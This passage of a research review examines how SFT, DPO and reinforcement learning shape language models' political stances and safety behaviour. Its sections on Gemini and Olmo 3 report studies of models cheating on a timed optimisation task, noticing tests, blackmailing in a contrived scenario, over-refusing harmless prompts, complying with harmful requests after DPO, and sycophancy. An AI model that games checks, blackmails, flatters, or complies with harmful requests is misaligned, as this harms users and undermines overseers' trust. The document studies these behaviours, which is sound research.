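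On average, the students leaned the same way as their teachers for each training path, test, pair of groups and student model, but only slightly. On covered questions, the agreement scores of paired teachers differed by an average of 0.63, while those of their students differed by 0.06 for OLMo-2-1B, 0.04 for Llama-3.2-3B and 0.02 for Qwen3-1.7B. On the 100 covered party questions, a difference of 0.04 is about four answers.

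Some of the transfer may again come from option numbers. WinoGrande has numbered options, and paired teachers differed by as much as 65 percentage points in how often they answered "1". A student that copied its teacher's habit might carry it over to the survey. That can't directly explain the transfer through MMLU, which uses letters, or GSM8K, which has no options.

A related effect is subliminal learning. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues prompted a model to love cats and had it continue sequences of random numbers. A second model trained only on those numbers also came to prefer cats. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect depends heavily on the set-up. It was strongest when they used LoRA to train a moderate number of added weights, and disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights. It also weakened when the system prompt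 (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) differed between training and testing. They did not find it in Llama 3.1.

Liu and colleagues also trained their students with LoRA and did not repeat this part with full fine-tuning, so the transfer they found could be specific to LoRA. But the survey questions looked quite different from the students' training data. That difference should have weakened the kind of transfer that Nief and colleagues studied, so the cause may be something else.

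### Does SFT last, or whatever comes first?

Bhatia et al. and Liu et al. always begin with SFT. When a stance from SFT survives later training, the reason could be that SFT makes lasting changes, or that whichever stage comes first does. Liu et al. had a practical reason for this order, since their base models could not answer with an option number until SFT taught them to.

Their results show that neither explanation is sufficient. The first SFT stage lost its effect when another SFT stage followed, so teaching a stance first with SFT does not guarantee that it lasts. A lean from DPO can survive a later stage that rewards only the other side. In one run, the researchers trained Llama on purely Republican answers with SFT, then on purely Democratic ones with DPO, and finally on purely Republican ones with GRPO. The final model still leaned Democratic. When they swapped the parties, the final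 model leaned Republican.

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) examines a different kind of preference, in models trained twice with DPO, once on pairs chosen for harmlessness and once on pairs chosen for helpfulness. When harmlessness came first, a model ranked the more harmless answer higher in 67.0 per cent of pairs after that stage and in 61.4 per cent after DPO for helpfulness. When helpfulness came first, accuracy on helpfulness fell from 66.1 to 55.4 per cent after the second stage. Both results stayed above the 50 per cent expected by chance, so the first preference partly survived even though it had been taught by DPO.

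Whether opinions from earlier training persist seems to depend a great deal on which method comes next. The closest test of this in Liu and colleagues' study used the instruction-tuned versions of the three models, which had already been through their developers' full post-training. After SFT on the opinion data, their agreement scores differed by only 0.02 on average from those of the models that had started as base models. SFT had apparently overwritten whatever the developers' training had taught the models about these questions. The starting point made more difference when training ended in DPO or GRPO.

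Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, ran DPO first and SFT second. The DPO loss rose again during SFT, which means the model was losing what it had learned from the preference comparisons. They also proved, for a simplified model, that on some datasets training in sequence never reaches the best compromise between the two goals, however long it continues. But they argue that forgetting also happens in the usual order, with SFT first, and that even a KL penalty can't prevent it. Their DPO stage also depended on SFT, because they made its reference model by fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

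Developers have reported a similar difference for general abilities. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the further training of existing frontier models, found that plain SFT could quickly damage these abilities, even when the data included general examples meant to protect them. DPO did much less harm, so the developers dropped SFT as a separate stage and added an SFT component to DPO where they needed one.

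Results from reasoning tasks complicate this picture. *SRFT* (2025) found that models scored worse on every benchmark when reinforcement learning came before SFT than when it came after. After reinforcement learning, the models seemed to learn little more from SFT, and the randomness of their outputs levelled off after about 90 steps. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) found that more than 20 steps of general SFT substantially reduced what a base model later gained from reinforcement learning. In these experiments, the first method limited what the second could do. However, mathematical skill may not respond to training as opinions do, and a low benchmark score does not show that a model has kept its earlier habits.

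Few researchers have tried preference optimization on base models without SFT, partly because it often works badly. *DiaTool-DPO* (2025) tested it on dialogues in which a model has to use software tools. Without SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model got worse on every measure but one. *A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (2024) reports that DPO, unlike SFT, damaged the early base model LLaMA-1. In *ORPO* (2024), Hong, Lee and Thorne trained base models on preference pairs in a single stage, but their loss combines SFT on the chosen response with a penalty for the rejected one, so their results can't separate the effects of the two methods.

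None of these experiments taught a model opposing political opinions with preference optimization first and SFT second. To test this order, researchers could first use SFT on arithmetic questions to teach a base model to answer with option numbers. They could then use DPO to give it a Republican lean, and finally use SFT on a corpus with 60 per cent Democratic answers. When SFT taught Llama the Republican lean first, a second SFT stage with that mixture made it Democratic, while DPO left it Republican. If SFT also reversed a lean that came from DPO, the method of the later stage would matter more than which lean came first.

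## Why might supervised fine-tuning move a model further than reinforcement learning?

In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a second round of SFT on balanced answers removed a political lean that DPO on balanced pairs left in place. Researchers have suggested several reasons why SFT might change a model more than other methods. Its example answers usually come from a source other than the model being trained, it may alter more of the network's weights, and its loss has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. Most of the evidence comes from studies of mathematics, science questions and the loss of old skills, so applying it to values usually means inferring from those results.

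### Answers the model would not have written

SFT data are usually off-policy, meaning that people or other models wrote the answers. PPO and GRPO train on-policy, on answers sampled from the model itself. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) argue that this difference explains why reinforcement learning preserves more of what a model could do before.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, with either SFT or GRPO on the same prompts. For SFT, DeepSeek R1 wrote the mathematics answers and GPT-4o the chemistry answers. GRPO rewarded only success and had no KL penalty. The researchers then tested unrelated skills, such as general knowledge and programming. The GRPO models kept these skills almost unchanged as they improved at the new task, but the SFT models that reached similar scores got worse at them. Both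 methods used learning rates between $10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$, with some higher ones for SFT, so the learning rate alone is unlikely to explain the gap.

The best predictor of forgetting was the KL divergence between the original model $\pi_0$ and the trained model $\pi_\theta$, measured on the new task:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi_\theta) = \sum_y \pi_0(y \mid x)\,\log\frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

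This measure is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and large if the trained model has become unlikely to give answers it used to give. A curve fitted to it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in forgetting among the language models.

In a toy version of the experiment, the figure was 96 per cent. A small network had to label images of digits, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, and any odd digit for an odd one. One SFT dataset labelled every even image 0 and every odd image 1. Reinforcement learning accepted any correct label, so the network could keep most of its existing behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues also calculated which correct labels would move the network least. SFT on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, so in this case the forgetting came from the choice of labels.

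Like a value-laden question, the toy task has many acceptable answers. SFT trains the model towards the one in the dataset, such as GPT-3.5's disclaimer, whereas a method that rewards any clear answer doesn't favour a particular one. Applying this reasoning to opinions is an inference from a task about digits, but Zhang and colleagues' results support it. When they used SFT on answers much like the model's own, its values barely changed.

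Reinforcement learning also differs from SFT in that it can learn from bad answers. To separate the two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on the chemistry questions:

| Method | Source of the answers | Learns from wrong answers | Old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | The model itself | Yes | Mostly kept |
| 1–0 Reinforce | The model itself | No | Mostly kept |
| SFT | Another model | No | Partly lost |
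| SimPO | Other models | Yes | Partly lost |

1–0 Reinforce amounts to SFT on the model's own correct answers, resampled during training. It behaved like GRPO, while SimPO behaved like SFT, so the source of the answers seems to matter more than whether the model also learns from wrong ones. But this comparison used only one task and one model, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that another team credits learning from wrong answers.

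*Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found that SFT causes much less forgetting if the model writes new training answers at the start of each epoch. Answers it wrote only once, before training, were not enough. As an exception, the study reports that SFT can cause less forgetting than reinforcement learning if the model starts with a single dominant kind of answer. A model that almost always gives neutral answers on abortion might be such a case.

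### A stance that never comes up cannot earn a reward

Suppose a developer wants a model to oppose immigration, which it now does with probability $p$. In a simplified setting where training adjusts only the log-odds of opposing, SFT on an opposing answer pushes the log-odds up in proportion to $1-p$. Basic reinforcement learning pushes them up by an average of $p(1-p)$, because the model earns the reward only when it gives an opposing answer. At $p = 0.30$, the two pushes are 0.70 and 0.21. At $p = 0.001$, they are 0.999 and about 0.001, so the push from SFT is a thousand times as strong.

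GRPO rescales the rewards, which narrows this gap but doesn't close it. The weight it gives to answer $i$, called the advantage, is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is the answer's reward, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. With eight samples, at least one opposes immigration 94 per cent of the time if $p = 0.30$, but only 0.8 per cent of the time if $p = 0.001$. If none does, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. *Selective Left-Shift* (2026) describes this problem in code generation. Without prior SFT, most of a model's programs contained syntax errors and earned almost nothing, so GRPO had no successes to build on.

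On-policy training therefore mostly reweights answers the model already gives. Shenfeld and colleagues prove an idealised version of this, in which training with a right-or-wrong reward converges on the fully successful model closest in KL divergence to the starting one. They note that real neural networks do not fully meet the proof's conditions.

Suppose a model's answers on immigration are 55 per cent supportive, 25 per cent neutral and 20 per cent opposed, and reinforcement learning rewards it for writing exactly three sentences. If all three kinds of answer meet this requirement equally often, the mix of stances should stay the same. If 60 per cent of neutral answers meet it but only 40 per cent of the others do, the successful answers are 49 per cent supportive, 33 per cent neutral and 18 per cent opposed. SFT on three-sentence answers from a chatbot that is always neutral would push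 the neutral share towards 100 per cent.

Reinforcement learning can get past this limit in stages, because each update changes what the model samples next, so an answer that was once very rare can become common. A forum post, *ProRL is a pretty hard counter*, disputes the claim that reinforcement learning only brings out existing capabilities.

### Reweighting can still change a great deal

Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, pretrained small models from scratch so that they knew exactly what the models had learned from. The data included mathematics solutions in three recognisable formats, two written as code and one in ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with PPO on school mathematics problems, rewarding correct answers regardless of format.

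Within the first epoch of PPO, a model with 150 million parameters was writing almost all its answers in one format, which wasn't always the one it had used most at the start. In one run, 62 per cent of its answers were initially in one code format and 28 per cent in another, TinyGSM, but TinyGSM took over during PPO. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first format in pretraining, the starting shares were similar, but PPO shifted the model towards the first format, even though TinyGSM had been more accurate. Overall accuracy fell as a result. A stronger KL penalty preserved some answers in another format.

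Reinforcement learning can therefore make a habit universal or nearly eliminate it, even when the reward has nothing to do with that habit. If one kind of writer in the pretraining text was both better at arithmetic and more opposed to immigration, reinforcement learning on arithmetic might strengthen both traits. Zhao and colleagues tracked formats, so extending their result to opinions is speculative. In another controlled setting, however, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that models learned to use each reasoning strategy on the problems it suited, so the share of each strategy followed the mix of problems. On that account, a stance would spread only if it came with a strategy that the training problems favoured.

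### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after each training stage. SFT left only 6 to 15 per cent of the weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 68.5 to 96.0 per cent unchanged. They count DPO and SimPO as reinforcement learning, so their result covers preference optimization too. In one test, they repeated DPO while freezing every weight that the first run had left unchanged. The second model did at least as well as the first on all five benchmarks.

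Much of the difference in how many weights change comes from rounding, so it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning leaves most of a model's values alone. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) explains that a change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size is lost in this format. For a weight of 0.01, the threshold is about 0.00004. The usual optimiser, Adam, typically moves a weight by at most about the learning rate in each step, whatever the size of the gradient. At a learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-6}$, the weight needs about 13 steps in the same direction before its rounded value changes, while at $5 \times 10^{-5}$ one step can be enough.

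Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99 per cent of weights received a non-zero gradient in each GRPO step, yet about 99 per cent kept the same rounded value. Higher learning rates changed more weights, but rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ made their training unstable. Shenfeld and colleagues used GRPO at higher rates, so that limit isn't universal. When they trained in a 32-bit format, the models performed the same and the sparsity of the weight changes disappeared. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports the same effect of rounding in five reinforcement learning set-ups with a 30-billion-parameter model.

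*The Path Not Taken* (2025) still found a gap when using a measure designed for bfloat16. SFT typically left 0.6 to 18.8 per cent of weights unchanged, while reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent unchanged. But this comparison doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the learning rate developers choose for it.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the source of the training answers is a major cause of the difference. SFT on a model's own correct answers left 91.2 per cent of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7 per cent. A KL penalty made almost no difference in GRPO, which left 69.8 per cent of weights unchanged with the penalty and 68.8 per cent without it. These results fit Shenfeld and colleagues' account, but some come from models released by other teams, so the learning rates may also have differed.

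The learning rate is a clear problem in Rajani, Gema and colleagues (2025), in *Scalpel vs. Hammer*. They trained the same OLMo 2 model on the same mathematics questions with GRPO or with SFT on DeepSeek R1's solutions. The table gives scores in per cent:

| Test | Before | GRPO | SFT, 1 epoch | SFT, 3 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 35 | 40 | 32 | 42 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80 | 78 | 73 | 56 |
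| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62 | 59 | 57 | 58 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 68 | 47 | 22 | 33 |

SFT did more damage, but GRPO also lowered the model's instruction-following score by 21 points. The researchers found that SFT moved the model much further in KL divergence, mostly early in training, and changed the weight matrices roughly 40 to 50 times as much. But SFT's learning rate was about 50 times as high, which they acknowledge is an important confound. Because the size of Adam's updates depends largely on the learning rate, this could account for nearly all of the difference in weight change.

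The same concern applies to values, because Bhatia and colleagues used a learning rate for SFT that was 40 times the one they used for PPO. If that difference explains much of why SFT shifted stances more than PPO did, SFT at PPO's learning rate should shift them far less in the same number of steps.

The amount of weight change is also a poor guide to behaviour. In Shenfeld and colleagues' toy experiment, three measures of weight change explained only 34 to 58 per cent of the variation in forgetting. Liu and colleagues reversed models' party leanings by training only LoRA's added weights, so a small update can evidently change an opinion.

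### A loss with no pull towards the starting model

A different explanation looks at what each method optimises. If training maximises a reward $r$ minus a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Solving for $r$ shows that any trained model implies a reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x$$

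DPO learns this implicit reward from pairs of answers. *Implicit Reward as the Bridge* (2025) derives SFT from the same framework, as a search for the reward that the example answers imply. But the KL term drops out in the derivation of ordinary SFT, so the loss does not penalize moving away from the base model. According to the paper, the model is therefore far from the base model by the time DPO begins.

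If SFT moves a model further because it lacks a KL term, adding one should preserve more of the base model's value-related stances. This is plausible, but the missing KL term can't be the whole explanation, because Shenfeld and colleagues' GRPO models stayed close to their starting point without one.

A method's objective also determines how it uses wrong answers. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, which is SFT on those of a model's own answers that pass a check. On the same prompts, GRPO reached 77.8 per cent accuracy, 10.9 points more than rejection-sampling fine-tuning. On questions unlike the training data, the difference was 3.0 points and could have been due to chance. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) offers a reason for such gaps. Rejection sampling copies whole successful answers, including features that didn't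 help them succeed. GRPO compares successes with failures on the same prompt and suppresses features more common among the failures.

A political stance could be one of those irrelevant features. If 7 of a model's 10 successful answers happened to favour immigration, SFT on those answers would teach the model to favour it. GRPO would do so only if the failed answers favoured immigration less often. Over many prompts, these chance leanings should roughly cancel out, so the effect would matter most with small datasets.

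### How DPO can make both answers less likely

*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) examines how a training step on one example changes a model's answers to others under SFT, DPO and GRPO. Roughly, the effect depends on the learning rate, how similarly the network processes the two examples, and how far its prediction on the trained example was from the target. SFT on a disclaimer about abortion should therefore affect answers about the death penalty to the extent that the network processes the two questions similarly.

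DPO behaves less intuitively because its loss depends on the chosen response's probability relative to the rejected one's. If the chosen response's probability falls from 0.020 to 0.010 and the rejected one's falls from 0.010 to 0.001, the ratio between them rises from 2 to 10 and the loss falls, although both responses have become less likely. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) reviews several analyses that found DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen response.

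The lost probability tends to go to the answer the model already found most likely. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) credits Ren and Sutherland with identifying this "squeezing effect" and traces it to the part of the update that pushes the rejected response down. For example, a model might have only three possible answers on immigration, with probabilities of 0.80 for neutral, 0.05 for support and 0.15 for oppose. One gradient step of size 1 that only pushes "oppose" down changes these to about 0.94, 0.03 and 0.03. Support also falls, even though the step didn't directly push it down.

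The other part of a DPO update raises the probability of the chosen response and can outweigh this effect. But the two responses often share much of their wording, so the two parts partly cancel. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that process images and text, found that squeezing arises when the rejected response already has a low probability under the model.

If squeezing carried over to stances, DPO would tend to strengthen the position that SFT had made most common. The high confidence of Liu and colleagues' DPO models fits that prediction, but the UltraFeedback results do not, because DPO lowered the share of neutral responses that SFT had raised. However, squeezing concentrates probability on particular wordings, and the most likely wording may not express the most common stance.

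### An experiment to separate the explanations

To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to compare different objectives on equal data and at an equal distance from the starting model. They could start with one SFT model and collect two sets of answers to the same prompts about climate change, one from that model and one from another, with the same mix of stances in each. For each set, they would train one copy of the starting model with SFT on the supportive answers, one with DPO on pairs of supportive and opposing answers, and one with a GRPO-style loss that weights each answer by its relative reward. Every run should use the same optimiser and 32-bit weights.

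Researchers would save checkpoints often and compare the ones that have the same KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the training prompts. They would then measure those checkpoints' stances on climate change and on topics that the training left out, such as the death penalty.

If outside answers matter only because they move a model further from where it started, all the copies should have similar stances at equal KL divergence. If the objective has an effect of its own, copies trained on the same answers with different objectives should still differ at equal KL divergence. Repeating each run at several learning rates would show whether stances depend on the size of the weight change when the KL divergence is the same.

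KL divergence measures changes in wording as well as in stance, so a copy that learns another model's phrasing may reach the limit before its opinions have moved much. Comparing copies at equal KL divergence could then make SFT on outside answers appear to change opinions less than it does in practice. The researchers should also report the change after equal amounts of training, since developers don't normally stop SFT at a chosen KL divergence.

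## Do released models show the same pattern?

The experiments described so far mostly used small models and one or two datasets. Developers of released models combine dozens of datasets, train in several stages and choose between candidate models along the way. Researchers have compared the stages for two such model families, Google's Gemini and the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3. After SFT alone, Gemini already behaved much like the finished model on safety tests. Olmo 3 became more cautious during SFT and less cautious again during DPO, so preference optimization did change its expressed values.

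### Gemini after SFT alone

In 2026, the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only gone through pretraining and trained them on Gemini's SFT data. The team then compared these SFT-only models with the production versions, which had also gone through later stages such as reinforcement learning. It measured:

- how often a model made the wrong decision in an "alignment dilemma", and how often it showed awareness of being in a test (the dilemmas came from a version of Petri that the team had reduced to single prompts)
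- how often a model refused harmless prompts that look harmful, and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones
- how often a model cheated when it had to optimise an algorithm and a script it could not edit timed the result
- how often various behaviours appeared in a model's reasoning and answers on 50,000 random, anonymised prompts from users of AI Studio, Google's platform for trying out its models.

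The team calls the results "remarkably similar" across these tests and says it had not expected this. It concludes that pretraining and SFT together cause most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties, and it plans to intervene at the SFT stage in future. The post is an informal research update. The team does not extend the claim to other model families and notes that future versions of Gemini may differ.

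Models with similar rates can still give different answers. Two models that each answer 50 of 1,000 harmful prompts unsafely both have a rate of 5 per cent, even if they fail on entirely different prompts. Mistakes by the automatic raters can also hide differences. The team warns that many of the behaviours flagged in the AI Studio test are probably false positives. Suppose a rater wrongly flags 4 per cent of innocent answers, and a behaviour's true rate is 0.5 per cent in one model and 1 per cent in the other. The measured rates would be about 4.5 and 5 per cent, so the behaviour would look only about a tenth more common in the second model when it is actually twice as common.

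The comparison also covers only the beginning and end of the later training. If one stage made Gemini more cautious and the next made it less so, the totals could still match. Because the team reports no results for the models before SFT, the comparison can't show how much pretraining and SFT each contributed.

A more serious difficulty is that a model generated the SFT examples, according to Google DeepMind's follow-up post, *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail*. The post also reports three "hereditary traits" that Gemini has after SFT alone and other models don't: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test scenario. If the model that generated the examples had been through reinforcement learning, SFT may have passed on what that model learned there.

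Suppose a developer uses reinforcement learning to stop model A from cheating on programming tasks, then uses A's answers for SFT on model B. B will rarely cheat after SFT, so its own reinforcement learning will have little to correct. Comparing B before and after reinforcement learning would suggest that SFT was responsible, although the behavior came from reinforcement learning on A. To rule this out, the developer would need SFT examples from people, or from models never trained with reinforcement learning.

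None of these tests was designed to measure stances on contested questions. Later training could have made Gemini more favourable to immigration without changing how often it cheats on programming tasks or refuses harmless requests. The Gemini result therefore supports Bhatia and colleagues' general view that later training largely preserves the profile left by SFT, but it doesn't test their claim about political and moral positions.

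### Olmo 3 during SFT and DPO

Olmo 3 7B Instruct went through two rounds of SFT. Its developers started the second round, Instruct SFT, from a checkpoint of the Think model, which had already learned to write out its reasoning. Ettinger and colleagues report that starting there instead of from the base model raised the average score on a set of benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8 and left no trace of the written-out reasoning in the model's answers. The developers next trained the model with DPO on about 260,000 pairs and then with reinforcement learning, which had no KL penalty according to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026).

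Sun and colleagues ranked the model's values after pretraining and after each of the four later stages. The ranking changed substantially during Instruct SFT and DPO, less during Think SFT, and least during reinforcement learning. Safety-related values ranked low after pretraining, as expected for a base model. Values such as "trauma responsiveness" and "age & developmental appropriateness" rose during Instruct SFT and fell during DPO, while values such as "luxury" and "goal orientation" rose during DPO. Most of the change during DPO came from the model refusing less often.

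The rise during SFT probably came from the training data. Ettinger and colleagues took 5.1 per cent of their Instruct SFT prompts (110,295 of 2.15 million) from three safety datasets. They took a larger share of their DPO prompts, 10.3 per cent (26,671 of 259,922), from the same datasets, so a shortage of safety prompts can't explain why the model became less cautious during DPO. The answers that the developers paired with those prompts matter more.

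### How the preference pairs rewarded compliance

Ettinger and colleagues made many of their pairs by having Qwen3 32B write the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters, write the rejected one. For other pairs, several models answered the prompt and GPT-4.1 scored their answers. They deliberately included weaker models and used the worst answer as the rejected response. They also added multi-turn conversations in which the two versions differed only in the final reply.

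They wanted a large difference in quality because an earlier attempt had failed. When they updated the UltraFeedback method with a better judge and newer models, the trained model averaged 55.4 on a set of benchmarks, about the same as the 55.5 it reached with the older OLMo 2 preference data. They suspected the newer models all answered too well, leaving little contrast between chosen and rejected responses. Including weak models raised the average to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4. Combining these pairs with those from the two Qwen models raised the average to 60.4.

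In his newsletter post *Olmo 3: America's truly open reasoning models*, Nathan Lambert, one of the developers, explains the team's intuition that a model learns more from the difference between the two answers than from the overall quality of the chosen one. He adds that Hugging Face's SmolLM3 uses a very similar method, with the same two Qwen models.

This helps explain why DPO had a larger effect on Olmo 3 than Bhatia and colleagues' account of standard preference data would suggest. Olmo's developers made the two answers differ more to create a gap in quality, but answers from a strong and a weak model can also differ in caution, and the size rule applies whether or not an answer is safe. If a user asks for dangerous instructions as part of a short story, and the small model declines while the large one writes the story, the rule makes compliance the chosen response.

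Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, found groups of pairs in Olmo's preference data in which the chosen response complied with an unsafe request. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the internal activations of a Llama model that had been trained on Olmo's SFT data, then looked for features that were more active for chosen responses than for rejected ones.

After DPO on Olmo's preference data, all four models tested (Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Olmo 3 7B and Olmo 3.1 32B) refused harmful requests less often. They also refused harmless requests less often, so DPO had made them more compliant in general. In one example, the SFT model declined an unsafe request and redirected the user, while the DPO model largely complied and added disclaimers.

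In its own account of these results, the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, 2026) writes that preference training improved Olmo's general capabilities but also made it more likely to comply with harmful requests. It attributes part of the increased compliance to training pairs in which the preferred response encouraged compliance and the rejected one discouraged it.

Other pairs may have contributed without favouring compliance. When Sun and colleagues trained Olmo's SFT checkpoint with DPO on the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, the model became less safe, although the chosen responses were safer than the rejected ones. Even the chosen responses were much less safe than Olmo's own would have been, and training on them apparently moved the model in their direction. The effect of a pair therefore depends on how its answers compare with the model's own, as well as with each other.

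The developers' overall safety score would not have revealed the change in the smaller model:

| Safety score | After Instruct SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

The 7-billion-parameter model's score rose slightly during DPO, the stage in which Sun et al. and Bhalla et al. found that models became less cautious. An overall score can hide such a change if it counts both harmful answers and needless refusals as errors, because a drop in needless refusals can offset a rise in harmful answers.

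DPO did not change every trait. Bhalla and colleagues found that Olmo's SFT data had already produced high scores on general tests of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and that DPO barely changed them. Few preference pairs in the DPO data had clearly sycophantic responses, apart from a small group about physics. DPO did increase sycophancy on prompts like those in that group.

### Caution and political stances

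Olmo 3's loss of caution doesn't show that DPO also changed its opinions on issues such as immigration. Ceron and colleagues found that post-training changed the strength of Olmo 3's policy stances but not their direction. Sun and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with Bhatia and colleagues' claim that preference optimization changes little, provided that claim applies only to stances and not to all values.

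The composition of the data supports this explanation. Political documents made up 2.3 per cent of the Olmo 3 DPO data that Ceron and colleagues sampled, while safety datasets supplied more than four times that share of the DPO prompts. Most of the political documents leaned left, but that doesn't show whether the chosen responses leaned further left than the rejected ones. If both answers in a pair favour a larger welfare state, training on that pair should do little to change the model's position on it.

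An earlier study of the OLMo family, *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025), compared OLMo's leanings on 32 US Supreme Court cases with the stances in its post-training data. The SFT dataset, Tulu, had relevant documents for only 15 of the cases, and UltraFeedback for only 10. The study found no significant correlation between OLMo's leanings and the stances in either dataset. With so few cases, only a correlation above about 0.5 for Tulu or 0.6 for UltraFeedback would have been significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate one.

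Caution and stances are partly linked, however. Fewer refusals may also explain why the neutral share fell in Bhatia and colleagues' UltraFeedback runs, and Olmo's DPO data includes 22,303 prompts from UltraFeedback. Running V-PRISM on Olmo 3's checkpoints, with refusals counted separately from balanced answers, would show whether DPO changed which side the model takes or only how often it takes one.

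The published evidence doesn't explain why Gemini and Olmo 3 differ. One possibility is that Gemini's SFT examples came from a model much like the production version, so later training changed little of what they taught. For Olmo 3, by contrast, GPT-4.1 wrote many of the SFT answers and Qwen models wrote many of the answers in the DPO preference pairs. Another possibility is that Google corrects unwanted changes before release, in which case a production model could resemble the SFT-only version even though later training had affected its safety.

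### Reinforcement learning and the choice of checkpoints

Sun and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning changed Olmo's values little because it rewarded only verifiable results. That doesn't quite match the account of Olmo's developers, Ettinger and colleagues. Their reinforcement learning for the Instruct model used general chat prompts as well as mathematics and code. It followed their recipe for the Think model, in which another language model judged the chat answers. As noted earlier, such judgements can favour a stance.

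The training was strong enough to change the model. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 23.5 to 44.3 during reinforcement learning, while its value ranking changed less than at any other stage. The rewards may have had little to do with caution. The model's sampled answers to a prompt may also have been about equally cautious, which would have left the judge no difference in caution to reward. Testing this would require the judge's scores for individual chat answers.

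The developers also influenced the model between training stages. They trained several DPO candidates with different learning rates, dataset sizes and length limits, and chose among them partly by what they call "vibe tests", in which people judge the answers informally. They then ran reinforcement learning on the candidate with the best average performance and on another that scored slightly lower but did better on the vibe test. They also used vibe tests to help choose the final model.

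Developers choose which candidate model to release, which makes it harder to attribute a value to a training stage. Suppose one DPO run produces a model that usually refuses to discuss suicide, another produces a model that responds with warmth and advice, and the developers release the second. Someone comparing the released checkpoints would attribute the warmth to DPO, although DPO also produced the model the developers rejected. When Ettinger and colleagues compared models in vibe tests, they almost always preferred the one that gave shorter, more direct answers, and they accepted lower scores on some benchmarks after DPO in exchange.

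### Other values and biases in Olmo 3

The Olmo 3 checkpoints are public, so other researchers have used them to study different traits. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) tests whether a model favours harmless options in both plain text and the user's part of a conversation. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) applies prospect theory, an economic account of how people respond to risk, to a model's choices between gambles. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tracks the share of its results that show a bias.

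| Trait and model | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for harmless options, 32B Instruct | No change | Sharp rise | No change in plain text |
| Preference for harmless options, 32B Think | Almost no change | Almost no change | Almost no change |
| Attitude to risk, 7B Instruct | Possibly the main change | No systematic change | No systematic change |
| Proportion of biased results, 7B | Roughly doubled, to 35.8% | Rose to 46.2% | Rose to 51.5% |

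The results for risk fit the view that SFT matters most. For gambles with explicit odds, two of the parameters that describe the model's choices were 1.27 and 1.13 after Think SFT and 0.88 and 0.80 after Instruct SFT. Neither parameter changed by more than 0.01 during DPO and reinforcement learning. But when the odds were implicit, one parameter fell from 2.40 after Instruct SFT to 1.50 after DPO and 1.25 after reinforcement learning. The paper finds no systematic effect of these later stages, so the drop may be noise, but how stable the parameters appear depends on the test.

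The proportion of biased results rose most during SFT and kept rising afterwards, by 10.4 percentage points during DPO and 5.3 during reinforcement learning. The increase came mostly from biases that the paper classes as shallow, while those it classes as deep stayed close to their pretrained level. Across eight post-training checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct, *Social Bias Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) found almost no change in which layers contained the neurons linked to social bias. The model's behaviour could still have changed, because the same neurons could have a stronger or weaker influence on its answers.

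In the first row of the table, DPO made the 32-billion-parameter Instruct model favour harmless options more, while Bhalla and colleagues found that DPO made a model of the same size refuse fewer harmful requests. Both results can be true, since a model that prefers the harmless of two options can still comply when a user asks for something harmful. "Safety" evidently covers more than one tendency, and these need not rise or fall together at each stage.

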